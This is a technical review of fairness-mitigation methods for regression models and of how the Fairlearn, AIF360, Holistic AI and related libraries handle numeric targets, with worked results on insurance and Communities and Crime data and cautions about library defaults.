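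FBO beat GDP\* on all five splits when the score was the mean squared error plus twice DPVar. With a weight of ten on DPVar instead of two, ITD did worse than GDP\* on all five. These splits all come from one small dataset, and with only five of them, even the same result on every split has a p-value of 0.0625. A lender with a similar dataset should try the linear penalty before training a neural network.

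The benchmark excludes barycentre methods because they require a finite number of groups. The sensitive attribute here is a set of ten percentages, so almost every community would be its own group. We therefore can't tell from the study how the bilevel method compares with post-processing when the sensitive attribute is simply sex or race.

### All three families on one dataset

Moriah and colleagues tested methods from all three families on the same regression task, pricing a French-style "glass breakage" cover in car insurance. They used confidential data from a real insurer. The original model excluded sex. The Rényi correlation in the table measures how strongly the premiums still depended on sex.

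| Method | Family | Rényi correlation | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | | 29.0% | €164.2 |
| Deleting four correlated features | pre | 18.3% | €170.6 |
| Removing linear correlation | pre | 27.7% | €163.0 |
| Resampling, adapted from FairSMOTE | pre | 28.1% | €164.9 |
| Reduction for bounded group loss | in | 31.7% | €164.3 |
| Redistribution between similar drivers | post | 29.1% | €164.7 |

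The methods had different aims, so they are hard to compare directly on fairness, where deleting features seems to do far better. The reduction limits each group's prediction error and isn't designed to make premiums independent of sex. Moriah and colleagues' redistribution method compares each driver with the five most similar drivers of the opposite sex and gradually reduces the difference. It worked very well by its own standard, cutting the summed difference between women and similar men from €17,448 to €603, but the Rényi correlation hardly changed.

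Moriah and colleagues had little linear correlation to remove, because they transformed only five numerical features and no linear correlation with sex exceeded 8%. They tried 100 values of α and found no pattern in the results, so the chosen model's slightly better accuracy may be due to chance.

The errors are hard to interpret too. Only 2.7% of contracts had a claim, and in the test data the average cost per contract was about €26, far below the root mean squared error of €164. Most of that error probably comes from claims that no model could predict. Comparing it with the error from charging everyone the same premium would show how much the models had learned, but the paper doesn't report that figure.

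No larger study appears to compare the three families on regression under one protocol. Lim and colleagues explain one method from each family for long-term insurance, but their case study covers only post-processing. For classifiers, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* evaluated 11,000 models.

### Choosing without a ranking

Nobody can therefore say which family usually gives the best trade-off for regression. Cruz and Hardt's result for thresholds doesn't settle the question, because it concerns equalized odds for yes-or-no decisions. The lender can still rule out most methods by its criterion and by whether it may use a new applicant's group:

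| Method | Family | What it targets | Needs a new applicant's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing linear correlation | pre | mean parity, for linear models | yes |
| FairReweighing | pre | separation | only if it is a feature |
| Convex penalties | in | similar predictions for people with similar outcomes | only if it is a feature |
| Reduction with cut-offs | in | full parity | only if it is a feature |
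| Reduction with group weights | in | bounded group loss | only if it is a feature |
| FBO and ITD | in | mean parity | no |
| Barycentre | post | full parity | yes |
| Averaging out the group | post | no use of the group through proxies | no |

If the lender may use group membership, the barycentre is the natural starting point for full parity between a few groups, because it works with any model and has the strongest theoretical support. Otherwise, the reduction is the main candidate. For mean parity, a linear penalty takes little enough compute to try first. Bounded group loss has the least evidence, because neither Agarwal and colleagues nor Moriah and colleagues reported whether the reduction lowered the error of the worst-predicted group.

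## What AIF360 and Fairlearn can do for regression

AIF360 and Fairlearn implement only two of the eight regression methods in the table above: removing linear correlation and the reduction for bounded group loss. Fairlearn also has a regression version of adversarial debiasing. Neither library offers the barycentre, FairReweighing or the reduction for full demographic parity.

As of June 2026, the latest releases were Fairlearn 0.14.0 (8 June 2026) and AIF360 0.6.1 (8 April 2024), according to Fairlearn's list of toolkits. AIF360 adds little to Fairlearn for regression, because its only method for making numerical predictions fairer runs Fairlearn's code.

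### The components

AIF360 has two interfaces. The original uses AIF360's own dataset classes. The newer one follows the conventions of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning, but lacks some of the original's functions. The table draws mainly on Fairlearn's *Mitigations* guide and AIF360's *scikit-learn-Compatible API Reference*.

| Component | Family | Accepts a numeric target? | Criterion enforced |
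|---|---|---|---|
| **Fairlearn 0.14.0** | | | |
| MetricFrame | measurement | yes | none |
| CorrelationRemover | pre | yes, because it changes only the features | no linear correlation between features and sensitive attribute |
| PrototypeRepresentationLearner | pre | no, designed for yes-or-no labels | demographic parity |
| ExponentiatedGradient | in | yes | bounded group loss |
| GridSearch | in | yes | bounded group loss, as a trade-off |
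| AdversarialFairnessRegressor | in | yes | demographic parity or separation |
| AdversarialFairnessClassifier | in | no | demographic parity or equalized odds |
| ThresholdOptimizer | post | no, but it accepts numeric scores | demographic parity, equalized odds, or equal true or false positive rates |
| **AIF360 0.6.1** | | | |
| Difference and ratio functions | measurement | yes, if the chosen metric does | none |
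| GridSearchReduction | in | yes | bounded group loss, as a trade-off |
| DeterministicReranking | post | yes, as scores for a ranking | chosen group proportions in a list |
| Reweighing | pre | no | labels independent of the group |
| ExponentiatedGradientReduction | in | no | criteria for classifiers |
| AdversarialDebiasing | in | no | equalized odds |
| Reject-option and equalized odds post-processing | post | no | criteria for classifiers |

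The disparate impact remover changes features without using labels, so it could also prepare data for a regression model. A lender would have to test whether AIF360's implementation runs on a dataset with a numeric target.

### Measuring the groups

Measurement is the easiest part. Fairlearn's MetricFrame takes a function that compares true values with predictions and applies it to each group. The function can be any measure of error, including one the lender writes.

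One measure is rarely enough. In Fairlearn's own example, two groups have two people each:

| | True value | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Group a | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Group b | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.5 |
| Group b | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The average absolute error is 0.05 in group a and 0.5 in group b, but the average signed error is 0.05 in group a and zero in group b. A lender that checked only for systematic overprediction would therefore think the predictions were better for group b.

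Because MetricFrame handles one group at a time, it can't directly compute the largest gap between two groups' distributions. But the function can return several numbers at once, so it could return the share of a group's predictions at or below each of, say, 100 cut-offs. The lender can then subtract one group's shares from the other's and take the largest difference.

AIF360's difference and ratio functions compare any metric between a "privileged" and an "unprivileged" group, and another function computes a metric for every combination of sensitive attributes. A lender can use these to compare average errors without MetricFrame. The older metric classes are less useful, since AIF360's *Fairness Metrics* page lists none for regression. The classes for binary labels count how many people have the "favourable" label, which makes no sense for a loan amount.

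### Demographic parity is missing from the reductions

Agarwal and colleagues designed reductions for both full demographic parity and bounded group loss, but Fairlearn offers only bounded group loss for regression. This is easy to miss because the *Mitigations* guide lists demographic parity, equalized odds and bounded group loss together for GridSearch, without separating the classification criteria from the regression ones.

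Several pages support this reading. The guide to the constraints defines demographic parity only for a binary classifier, and an older version lists bounded group loss as the only constraint for regression. The current *Mitigations* guide bases GridSearch's regression mode on only the 2019 paper's section on bounded group loss. The release notes for 0.13.0 and 0.14.0 mention no new constraint for regression.

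Forcing the classification constraint onto numeric predictions wouldn't produce full parity anyway. Fairlearn's DemographicParity class compares the average of the model's outputs in each group with the overall average. That average is the selection rate when outputs are yes or no, but the mean prediction when they are numbers, so at best the class would check mean parity. It would find no violation among the six applicants in the earlier example, because both groups average 50.

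The adversarial regressor is therefore Fairlearn's only option for a lender that wants full parity in a numeric prediction, and its default settings are unlikely to achieve it.

### Choosing between ExponentiatedGradient and GridSearch

Both reductions accept bounded group loss, but they use it differently. ExponentiatedGradient tries to meet the loss limit, which the user sets with `upper_bound`. GridSearch trains a set of models with different group weights, ten by default, and picks the one with the lowest value of

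(1 − w) × overall loss + w × constraint violation.

The setting `constraint_weight` sets w, which defaults to 0.5. For bounded group loss, the violation is the loss of the worst-predicted group. Fairlearn's example reports this loss without subtracting the limit, so the formula treats models the same way whether or not they meet the limit. A lender that uses GridSearch should check afterwards that the chosen model meets it.

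The default of ten models is also small when there are many groups. With four groups, trying just two weights for each would take 16 models.

The random mixture of models that ExponentiatedGradient returns is easier to deal with in regression than in classification. Fairlearn gives users access to the probabilities in the mixture, so a lender can average the models' predictions instead of drawing one at random. Suppose that two equally likely models predict $40,000 and $60,000 for someone who can afford $50,000. A random draw is always wrong by $10,000, but the average is exactly right. Averaging never increases the expected absolute or squared error, so if the random version meets the limit for a group, the averaged version does too. (This assumes that all predictions stay within the range set for the loss, which is explained below.)

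Linear regression and most tree methods accept the example weights that both reductions need, but scikit-learn's nearest-neighbour regression doesn't. If the base model takes the weights under another name, as a scikit-learn pipeline does, the user has to give that name in `sample_weight_name`.

The base model should also minimize the same loss that the constraint limits. If the constraint limits absolute error but the base model is ordinary linear regression, which minimizes squared error, the reduction does not solve the intended problem. It may still help, but Agarwal and colleagues' guarantees no longer apply.

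### AIF360's wrapper on law-school grades

AIF360's demonstration notebook for GridSearchReduction has this mismatch, but the method still narrowed the gap. The notebook uses AIF360's built-in data on law students to predict their grades from admission test scores and undergraduate grades. It rescales the grades to run from 0 to 1, leaves race out of the features and limits the search to ten models. The table gives the average absolute error on the test data.

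| | Ordinary linear regression | GridSearchReduction |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 0.0934 | 0.0962 |
| Black students | 0.1173 | 0.1034 |
| White students | 0.0915 | 0.0957 |
| Gap | 0.0257 | 0.0077 |

The error fell by 12% for Black students and rose by 5% for white students. About three quarters of the reduction in the gap came from better predictions for Black students, and the rest came from worse predictions for white students. Overall error rose by 3% because Black students made up only 7.5% of the test set, a share inferred from the averages.

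This is useful because the published tests of the reduction didn't report whether it helped the worst-predicted group. But it is a single run on one split of an easy dataset, meant to show how the code works, so it is weak evidence about other data.

The same figures show how much `constraint_weight` matters. GridSearch chooses between models using their errors on the training data. If those errors were the same as in the table, the default weight of 0.5 would give the ordinary model a score of 0.105 and the fairer one 0.100, so GridSearch would pick the fairer one. With a weight of 0.1, the scores would be 0.096 and 0.097, and it would pick the ordinary model. A comparison that uses a single weight therefore shows only one point on GridSearch's trade-off curve.

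The notebook requests bounded group loss in AIF360 with the keyword "GroupLoss", but AIF360's reference page for the class lists no setting for the loss limit. To set one, a user has to build the constraint in Fairlearn and pass it in. The page also describes `score` as returning mean accuracy, which is useless for a loan amount. Many scikit-learn tools call `score` automatically when they tune a model, so a lender should give them an error measure to use instead.

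### Values outside the range

The most dangerous setting in both libraries is the range of the loss. Fairlearn's SquareLoss and AbsoluteLoss take a minimum and a maximum, and replace any value outside that range with the nearest end of it. If the true value is 0.9 and the prediction is 1.3, the squared error depends on the range:

- With a range of 0 to 2, it is (1.3 − 0.9)² = 0.16.
- With a range of 0 to 1, the prediction counts as 1, so it is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01.

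The second range makes the error look 16 times smaller. A lender could easily make this mistake by using the smallest and largest amounts in its training data as the range. Linear regression can predict values outside that range, and the reduction would then underestimate the error for the people with the most extreme predictions. If those people are mostly in one group, the reduction may give that group too little weight.

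The effect is much worse when the target isn't scaled. Fairlearn's ZeroOneLoss, the default loss in AIF360's GridSearchReduction, is the same as AbsoluteLoss with a range of 0 to 1. Suppose a lender keeps this default and predicts amounts in dollars. If someone can afford $20,000 and the model predicts $35,000, the loss clips both numbers to 1, so the error is zero. The same happens for every applicant whose true and predicted amounts are both at least one dollar. The model then appears perfect for every group, and GridSearch has no basis for choosing between its candidates. The code still finishes, so the lender gets a model that looks like the result of bias mitigation.

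To avoid this, a lender should set a range that covers every plausible outcome and prediction. It can then compare the group losses that the constraint computes with those that MetricFrame computes using scikit-learn's absolute error. The scikit-learn function doesn't clip values, so a mismatch means the range is too narrow.

The limit on group loss has to be in the same units as the loss. If a lender divides amounts by $100,000 so that they run from 0 to 1, an average error of $4,000 becomes 0.04. An error of that size becomes 0.0016 when squared, so a limit of 0.04 on squared error would allow typical errors of around $20,000.

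### The adversarial regressor

Fairlearn's AdversarialFairnessRegressor is the only component in either library that aims at demographic parity or separation for a predicted number. Fairlearn calls separation "equalized odds" here too. The component applies adversarial debiasing to a neural network trained on squared error. The sensitive attribute can have two or more groups, or it can be one or more numbers, such as age.

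#### The default settings

The defaults in Fairlearn's reference page are only a starting point. The predictor has no hidden layers, so it is linear, and it is trained in one pass over the data, in batches of 32. With 1,000 applicants, that is 32 updates. At the default learning rate of 0.001, each update typically moves a weight by about 0.001, so training moves each weight by roughly 0.03 at most. If the features are on an ordinary scale and the target is in dollars, the model will still predict amounts close to zero for everyone. It will also look almost perfectly fair, because its predictions barely differ between groups.

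The lender should therefore standardize the target (subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation), train for many more rounds and compare the error with that of a constant prediction. It should also turn on shuffling, which is off by default. Without shuffling, if the file lists all the men before all the women, most batches contain only one sex, and the adversary learns to predict whichever sex was in the most recent batches.

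The adversary's design determines which kind of parity the method can reach. Its setting works like the predictor's, so the default should give a linear adversary. A linear adversary would miss differences in spread, just as the plain logistic regression would find no gap among the six applicants, so it can enforce mean parity at best. Adding a hidden layer lets the adversary detect those differences, but the training problems described earlier for classifiers still apply.

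Automatic tuning can also undo the mitigation. The regressor's `score` function returns R², the share of the variance in the outcome that the model explains, and does not measure fairness. If a lender uses a standard tool to set the strength of the fairness term by this score, the tool will tend to select the weakest setting.

#### Whole-number targets

Loan amounts in whole dollars may cause a less obvious problem. According to Fairlearn's guide to adversarial mitigation, both the classifier and the regressor infer the type of the target from its data type:

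| Target | Treated as | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| two distinct integers or strings | binary | cross-entropy |
| more than two distinct integers or strings | categories | cross-entropy |
| decimal numbers (floats) | a number | squared error |

If this applies to the regressor, a column of 3,000 different whole-dollar amounts becomes 3,000 separate categories. Predicting $10,001 for someone who can afford $10,000 would then be as wrong as predicting $50,000, and the model could never predict an amount missing from its training data.

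The regressor's reference page contradicts the guide, since it gives squared error as the training loss with no exception for integers. But the page also includes a warning that users must supply all classes in the first call to `fit` if the target is discrete, which would be unnecessary if the regressor always treated the target as a number. The warning may be left over from text shared with the classifier.

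A lender can avoid the question by standardizing the target, which turns whole dollars into decimals. It should then convert the predictions back to dollars and check that some are amounts that don't occur in the training data.

The guide applies similar rules to the sensitive attribute, so its data type matters too. Ages stored as integers would become dozens of unrelated categories, so a 40-year-old would be as different from a 41-year-old as from an 80-year-old. The code may treat ethnic groups stored as 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 as points on a scale. Ages should therefore be stored as floats, and group names as text.

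### Thresholds and rankings

Two post-processing components accept numeric scores, but neither returns a fairer number.

Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer turns scores into yes-or-no decisions. According to Fairlearn's guide, the scores can come from a regression model, which helps because many distinct scores give the method many possible thresholds. But the labels used to fit it must be binary. One of Fairlearn's tests, reproduced in Snyk's *How to use the fairlearn.postprocessing.ThresholdOptimizer function in fairlearn*, changes a single label to 2 and checks that this raises an error. That test comes from an older version, but the current guide still describes the output as binary.

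A lender could use the predicted amount as a score and whether each past borrower repaid as the outcome. The lender would then get approvals with, for example, equal selection rates. The predicted amounts would stay the same, so this works for deciding who gets a loan but not how much to lend.

AIF360 has a dataset class called RegressionDataset, but its support for regression is limited. The algorithm that uses this class, DeterministicReranking, builds a shortlist with chosen proportions of each group. For example, an employer with a predicted performance score for each of 200 candidates could ask for a list of ten, half of them women. The algorithm changes who appears on the list and in what order, but it isn't designed to make the scores more accurate for either group or to equalize score distributions across groups.

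According to AIF360's documentation, RegressionDataset also drops rows with missing values, converts each sensitive attribute to privileged or unprivileged, and normalizes the values when it loads data. A lender that then measures errors will get them in normalized units, and can compare only two groups on each attribute unless it kept the original column.

### What AIF360's classification methods do with a number

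Most of AIF360's other algorithms expect yes-or-no labels. How they handle a loan amount depends on how it is passed to them. Some of the details below come from the source code of version 0.2.3, which is much older than 0.6.1. However, the current documentation still describes these algorithms as classification methods.

#### An error

When a user gives AIF360 a continuous label, the safest outcome is an error. Most of the original algorithms use the BinaryLabelDataset class, which has one favourable and one unfavourable label, and AIF360's current documentation specifies an error if the data contain any other value. A lender that loads a column of loan amounts this way will learn immediately that the class doesn't support them.

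#### A silent conversion

AIF360's StandardDataset, which prepares data for these algorithms, instead changes the label values that the user lists as favourable to 1 and all others to 0, without a warning. If a lender lists only $20,000 as favourable, someone who can afford exactly $20,000 gets a 1, while people who can afford $19,999 or $25,000 get a 0.

The user can also set a sensible cut-off by supplying a rule, such as "at least $20,000". The algorithms will then run correctly, but they will be solving a classification problem, which discards some of the information in the numeric outcome. A paper that reports AIF360 results on a dataset with a numeric outcome should therefore state the rule.

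#### A wrong result

The worst outcome is code that runs but gives meaningless results. This can happen in AIF360, which checks the labels when the user creates a dataset, but a program can overwrite them later. If it does, AIF360's original Reweighing code changes the weights only of people whose label exactly equals the favourable or unfavourable value.

Suppose a lender replaces the labels of 1,000 applicants with 1,000 different loan amounts, scaled from 0 to 1. Only the lowest amount is exactly 0 and only the highest is exactly 1. If 600 applicants are men and the highest amount belongs to a man, his weight becomes 1 × 600 / (1,000 × 1) = 0.6. If the lowest belongs to a woman, her weight becomes 0.4. The other 998 weights don't change, so the method has almost no effect.

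With a continuous outcome, the scikit-learn version of Reweighing could make the smaller group count for less instead of removing a connection between group and outcome. AIF360's documentation describes a list of classes and a separate weight for each combination of group and class, so if the code accepts loan amounts, each distinct amount becomes a class. With 60 men and 40 women who can all afford different amounts, the formula P(a)P(y)/P(a, y) gives each man a weight of 0.6 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 0.6 and each woman a weight of 0.4. The women's share of the total weight falls from 40% to 16/52, or 31%. FairReweighing avoids this problem by using densities.

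AdversarialDebiasing would fail in another way. AIF360's code trains it with a loss designed for labels of 0 and 1, then converts every output above 0.5 to the favourable label and the rest to the unfavourable one. If amounts scaled from 0 to 1 got past the label check, training could finish without an error, but the predictions would take only two values. Counting the distinct predictions is a quick way to catch this.

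AIF360's wrapper for the exponentiated gradient reduction is more limited than the Fairlearn class it wraps. That class also supports bounded group loss, but AIF360's notebook describes the reduction only as a method for fair classification. For regression, a lender would do better to call Fairlearn's class directly.

### Maintenance

Fairlearn is more actively maintained than AIF360. It has had four releases since AIF360's last one: 0.11.0 (October 2024), 0.12.0 (December 2024), 0.13.0 (October 2025) and 0.14.0 (June 2026). These dates come from piwheels' *fairlearn* listing. Fairlearn's documentation is already for a development version of 0.15.0.

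Little of this work concerns regression. Fairlearn added its newest regression component, AdversarialFairnessRegressor, in version 0.8.0 in October 2022. Fairlearn's *v0.12.0* notes list fixes to CorrelationRemover, including to its default constructor and the formula in its documentation, so that version or later is safer for anyone who uses the class. Fairlearn's *v0.14.0* notes list mostly compatibility changes, such as support for Python 3.13.

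For classifiers, the most useful recent change is in Fairlearn *v0.13.0*, which lets ThresholdOptimizer leave a small gap between groups instead of closing it exactly. This option doesn't cover equalized odds, the criterion on which Cruz and Hardt found that thresholds did so well. A researcher who compares ThresholdOptimizer with other methods on equalized odds will therefore repeat one of the errors Cruz and Hardt criticized, by requiring exact equality from post-processing but not from the other methods.

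AIF360's slower release pace is a practical risk for regression in particular, because its GridSearchReduction depends on Fairlearn's code, which has changed four times since AIF360's last release. A lender that uses GridSearchReduction should record the versions of both libraries and rerun the law-school notebook after any upgrade. The lender can avoid the dependence by using Fairlearn's GridSearch, which offers the same method and lets the user set the loss and its range directly.

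## Running a regression comparison with the libraries available

Fairlearn has no post-processing method that outputs numeric predictions, so comparing all three families of methods on a numeric target requires another library. The main candidate is Holistic AI, an open-source Python library from the company of the same name. It has two regression methods in each family, and its tutorials apply most of them to the same data.

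### What the other libraries offer

Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.mitigation* page and the library's tutorials show which methods accept a number:

- **Pre-processing:** the correlation remover and the disparate impact remover
- **In-processing:** exponentiated gradient and grid search
- **Post-processing:** the Wasserstein barycentre and a "plug-in estimator", which also tries to give the groups similar distributions of predictions

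Holistic AI's documentation is incomplete. The *Mitigation* page, which matches methods to tasks, carries an "under construction" notice. The *ExponentiatedGradientReduction* page lists five fairness constraints, all for classifiers. The source code also accepts bounded group loss, so the method works for regression, but only if users know to request that constraint by name. As of February 2026, the latest release listed by Ecosyste.ms was version 1.0.14, then about a year old.

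EquiPy is a smaller Python package that performs only the barycentre step. *EquiPy* (Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.0.11, which can make the whole adjustment or only part of it. In the paper's example, boosted trees predict the logarithm of people's incomes from US census data. Correcting the predictions for ethnicity raised the mean squared error from 0.544 to 0.552, or 1.5%. EquiPy can also correct for several sensitive attributes, one after another. But its unfairness measure adds up the gaps for each attribute separately, so it can be zero while gaps remain between combinations of attributes.

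In R, fairmodels can measure the fairness of regression models. It builds on DALEX, a package for explaining models. Its *Fairness check regression* estimates parity, separation and sufficiency using classifiers that predict each person's group, so the results depend on the quality of those classifiers, as with the density ratios of Steinberg and colleagues. The approach is marked as experimental. The current documentation is for version 1.2.2. For mitigation, R users can try mcboost, which adds post-processing for regression, according to mlr3fairness.

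FairPy is marked as supporting regression in its own comparison with other libraries, but all its metrics are for classification or ranking. Its only methods that can be used for any task are three pre-processing methods, including the disparate impact remover. The comparison also wrongly lists Fairlearn as not supporting regression, and it dates FairPy's latest release to March 2023.

*Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 tools and found that 52 worked with classification and 34 with regression. Broad counts of regression support like this one are hard to trust because the study relied largely on documentation, which would overstate FairPy's support. Only 32% of the tools were actively maintained.

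SAP's *FairMLRegression* is a commercial option for companies that keep their data in SAP's HANA database. It enforces bounded group loss on boosted trees, with squared or absolute error, and leaves the sensitive attribute out of the model by default. According to the undated reference page, the loss limit must be a whole number, but the example on that page uses 0.5. A user whose target runs from 0 to 1 would need to check that the software accepts decimals, because a limit of 1 would allow almost any error.

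OxonFair, the threshold library of Delaney and colleagues, handles only yes-or-no decisions. It becomes useful if the lender turns the number into a decision.

The choice of library depends mainly on the fairness criterion:

| Goal | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Full parity between two groups | Holistic AI's barycentre |
| Full parity with more groups, or a partial correction | EquiPy |
| Mean parity for a linear model | the correlation remover in Fairlearn or Holistic AI |
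| Bounded group loss | exponentiated gradient in Fairlearn or Holistic AI; SAP for data in HANA |
| Separation | Fairlearn's adversarial regressor, or one's own code for FairReweighing |
| Parity or equal error rates at a known cut-off | OxonFair, or Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer |

A researcher can mix libraries in one comparison, as long as every method gets the same split and the same code computes all the metrics.

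### A worked run on Communities and Crime

Holistic AI's *Bias Measuring and Mitigation in Regression Tasks* tutorial applies one method from each family to the Communities and Crime data. The target is each community's crime rate, scaled from 0 to 1.

#### The split and the base model

The tutorial puts 1,594 communities in the training set and 399 in the test set. It groups them by a variable for the white share of the population, with values above 0.5 in group A and the rest in group B. The dataset rescales its variables, so 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that half the residents are white.

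The base model is a linear regression with 101 features and a root mean squared error of 0.142 on the test set. The tutorial says it excludes the protected attributes, but the features still include the percentage of Black residents. They also include a state code, which the regression treats as a quantity, and a cross-validation fold number, which is unrelated to crime. A careful comparison would remove these columns and rerun the base model before trying any mitigation, because removing the racial percentage might narrow the gap by itself.

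#### The three methods

For pre-processing, the tutorial applies the correlation remover to the features and refits the regression. For in-processing, it runs exponentiated gradient with bounded group loss. It sets the range of the loss from −0.1 to 1.3, which sensibly leaves room for predictions outside the range of the target. For post-processing, it fits the barycentre on the training predictions and then adjusts the test predictions.

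The table gives the main printed results. "Difference" is group A's average prediction minus group B's. "Largest gap" is the largest difference between the groups' distribution functions. "Error ratio" is group A's root mean squared error divided by group B's, so 1 means equal errors.

| | Error | Difference | Largest gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.142 | −0.374 | 0.767 | 0.614 |
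| Correlation remover | 0.188 | −0.033 | 0.217 | 0.375 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.169 | −0.373 | 0.699 | 0.715 |
| Barycentre | 0.190 | −0.034 | 0.181 | 0.373 |

The correlation remover and the barycentre remove about nine tenths of the difference between the groups' average predictions and raise the error by about a third. Exponentiated gradient leaves that difference almost unchanged but brings the groups' errors closer together.

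The tutorial concludes that the barycentre did best and exponentiated gradient worst. But most of its metrics measure parity, which bounded group loss, the constraint used with exponentiated gradient, doesn't target. On the error ratio, exponentiated gradient is the only one of the three methods that improves on the base model.

The signs of the metrics also need careful interpretation. A negative difference in average scores here means that the model predicts less crime in group A, which is usually the better result for a community. The tutorial's guide to the metrics describes a negative difference as bias against group A.

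#### Working out each group's results

The tutorial doesn't print each group's error, but its other figures are enough to calculate it. The printed ratios of selection rates fit a test set with 339 communities in group A and only 60 in group B. At the median prediction, for example, 140 communities in group A and all 60 in group B are above the cut-off, which gives the printed ratio of 0.413. With the group sizes, the overall error and the error ratio, anyone can solve for the two errors:

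| | Error, group A | Error, group B | Group A in the top fifth of predicted crime | Group B in the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.127 | 0.206 | 9% | 80% |
| Correlation remover | 0.135 | 0.361 | 18% | 33% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.158 | 0.221 | 11% | 73% |
| Barycentre | 0.137 | 0.366 | 19% | 28% |

Exponentiated gradient improved the error ratio by levelling down. Group A's error rose by about a quarter, and group B's also rose slightly. The increase in group B could be noise, but there is no sign of the improvement that bounded group loss is meant to produce.

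The likely cause is the loss limit. The tutorial sets it to 0.001 for squared error, but the base model's squared error is 0.020 overall and 0.043 in group B. Reweighting a linear regression is unlikely to reduce the error that far. When the limit cannot be met, the algorithm keeps raising the weight of the worst-predicted group, which is probably group B. If the training set has the same proportions as the test set, it has about 240 communities from group B, and a regression with 101 features could easily overfit them. The code still returned a model, although the original algorithm is supposed to return none if the limit is impossible. A better approach is to fit a model to group B alone, measure its error by cross-validation, and set the limit no lower than that error.

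The correlation remover and the barycentre, by contrast, bring the groups' predictions together but raise group B's error by about three quarters. Group B's average prediction falls from 0.54 to 0.26, so if the original predictions were roughly right on average, the new ones are much too low. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the predictions are used. If recorded crime partly reflects heavier policing, the lower predictions might be closer to the truth, but the error can't show this because it is measured against the recorded figures.

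Working backwards also shows that one metric is mislabelled. The tutorial prints a "Statistical Parity Q50" of −0.706 for the base model, where "Q50" suggests a cut-off at the median. The difference at the median is −0.587 (about 41% − 100%). The printed figure matches the top fifth, where the rates are 9.4% and 80%. Recomputing one or two metrics by hand is an easy way to find such mistakes.

#### Two more methods on the same split

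Holistic AI's *Bias measuring and mitigation with Disparate impact remover* uses the same split. The error is 0.161, the difference in average predictions is −0.198 and the largest gap is 0.495. This method therefore removes about half of the difference with less than half of the increase in error.

It isn't clear from this whether the disparate impact remover is more efficient than the barycentre or just makes a smaller change. A fair comparison would apply half of the barycentre adjustment, which would leave a difference of about −0.20. If the base model's predictions are close to the best possible, half of the adjustment adds a quarter of the squared error that the full adjustment adds. The root mean squared error would then be about 0.155, slightly lower than the disparate impact remover's 0.161. EquiPy's `epsilon` setting, which is the share of the original unfairness to keep, allows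 this partial adjustment.

Holistic AI's *Bias Mitigation with Plugin Estimator and Calibrator* standardizes the target first, so the error of 0.923 it reports is in standard deviations and can't be compared directly with 0.142. Standardizing also changes the base model's difference in average predictions from −0.374 to −1.604, so one standard deviation is about 0.233. In the original units, the plug-in estimator's error is 0.215.

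That is still poor, since predicting the average crime rate for every community would give an error of about 0.233. The largest gap is 0.240, so the method also did worse than the barycentre on parity. Holistic AI's *PluginEstimationAndCalibration* page lists the number of thresholds and the regularization strength as adjustable, but the tutorial uses only the defaults.

#### Why this run ranks nothing

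The run illustrates the procedure, but one split with 60 communities in the smaller group can't rank the methods. If the groups of 339 and 60 communities came from the same distribution, the largest gap would still average about 0.12 and would exceed 0.19 about one time in twenty. The barycentre's gap of 0.181 is therefore compatible with perfect parity, and the correlation remover, with a gap of 0.217 here, could easily have the smaller gap on another split.

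Each method also ran with one setting. To turn the tutorial into a comparison, a researcher would repeat it on many splits, give the methods equal tuning budgets, and compare their errors at the same gap. Separate comparisons for parity and bounded group loss would avoid penalizing a method for failing to meet a criterion it wasn't designed for.

### When to write the barycentre step oneself

Holistic AI's *WassersteinBarycenter* class takes exactly two groups, and EquiPy covers most other cases. Writing custom code for the correction makes sense if the lender's scoring system doesn't run Python, or if the lender wants a rule that neither package offers, such as a limit on how far any prediction can move. The code is short. It stores each group's predictions for people who weren't in the training data, then applies the barycentre formula given earlier to each new applicant. For a partial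 correction, it mixes the result with the original prediction. The six applicants from the earlier sections are a good test of the code. With equal weights, their predictions should become 30, 50 and 70 in both groups.

Separate data matters because a model's predictions can be distributed differently for its own training data than for new people. Fernandes Machado and colleagues advise against reusing the training data unless nothing else is available. The Holistic AI tutorial reuses it, which is probably a small problem for linear regression but could be a large one for boosted trees that overfit.

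### When to turn the number into a yes or no

If the lender will use the predicted number only to apply a fixed cut-off, it should usually evaluate the resulting decisions rather than the predictions. Suppose it offers a single loan of $20,000 and needs to know only whether each applicant can afford it. If it predicts $60,000 for someone who can afford $40,000, the regression error is large, but approving the loan is still correct. A much smaller error, predicting $21,000 for someone who can afford $19,000, leads it to approve a loan the applicant can't afford.

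If the lender's target is "can afford at least $20,000", it can use group thresholds and equalized odds, which have much stronger evidence behind them than any regression method. It can also use OxonFair to set a minimum true positive rate for every group, which avoids levelling down.

Regression methods can still help with a yes-or-no decision. *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, by Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen, proves that when a classifier can use group membership, the most accurate one under demographic parity comes from solving a fair regression problem and applying a cut-off of 1/2. The lender could therefore apply the barycentre to its estimated probabilities and approve everyone whose adjusted probability is above 50%.

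The lender should keep the number if the amount itself matters, or if several users will apply different cut-offs. In finance, the cut-off is often unknown when the model is built, which is why *Explainable post-training bias mitigation* (2025) recommends measuring bias across cut-offs.

### How practitioners use fairness libraries

Most public code that uses these libraries is for learning. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) studied 204 GitHub projects that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries, including AIF360 and Fairlearn but not Holistic AI. About 71% were tutorials or explorations. The other 60 dealt with real applications, such as credit approval and predicting disease.

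In those 60 projects, in-processing made up 45% of the mitigation, pre-processing 38% and post-processing 17%. The paper's table of uses gives slightly different shares (25, 16 and 8 out of 49) in the same order. The numbers are small and cover only public code, so they are weak evidence of what banks or insurers do, and they don't measure how well the methods work.

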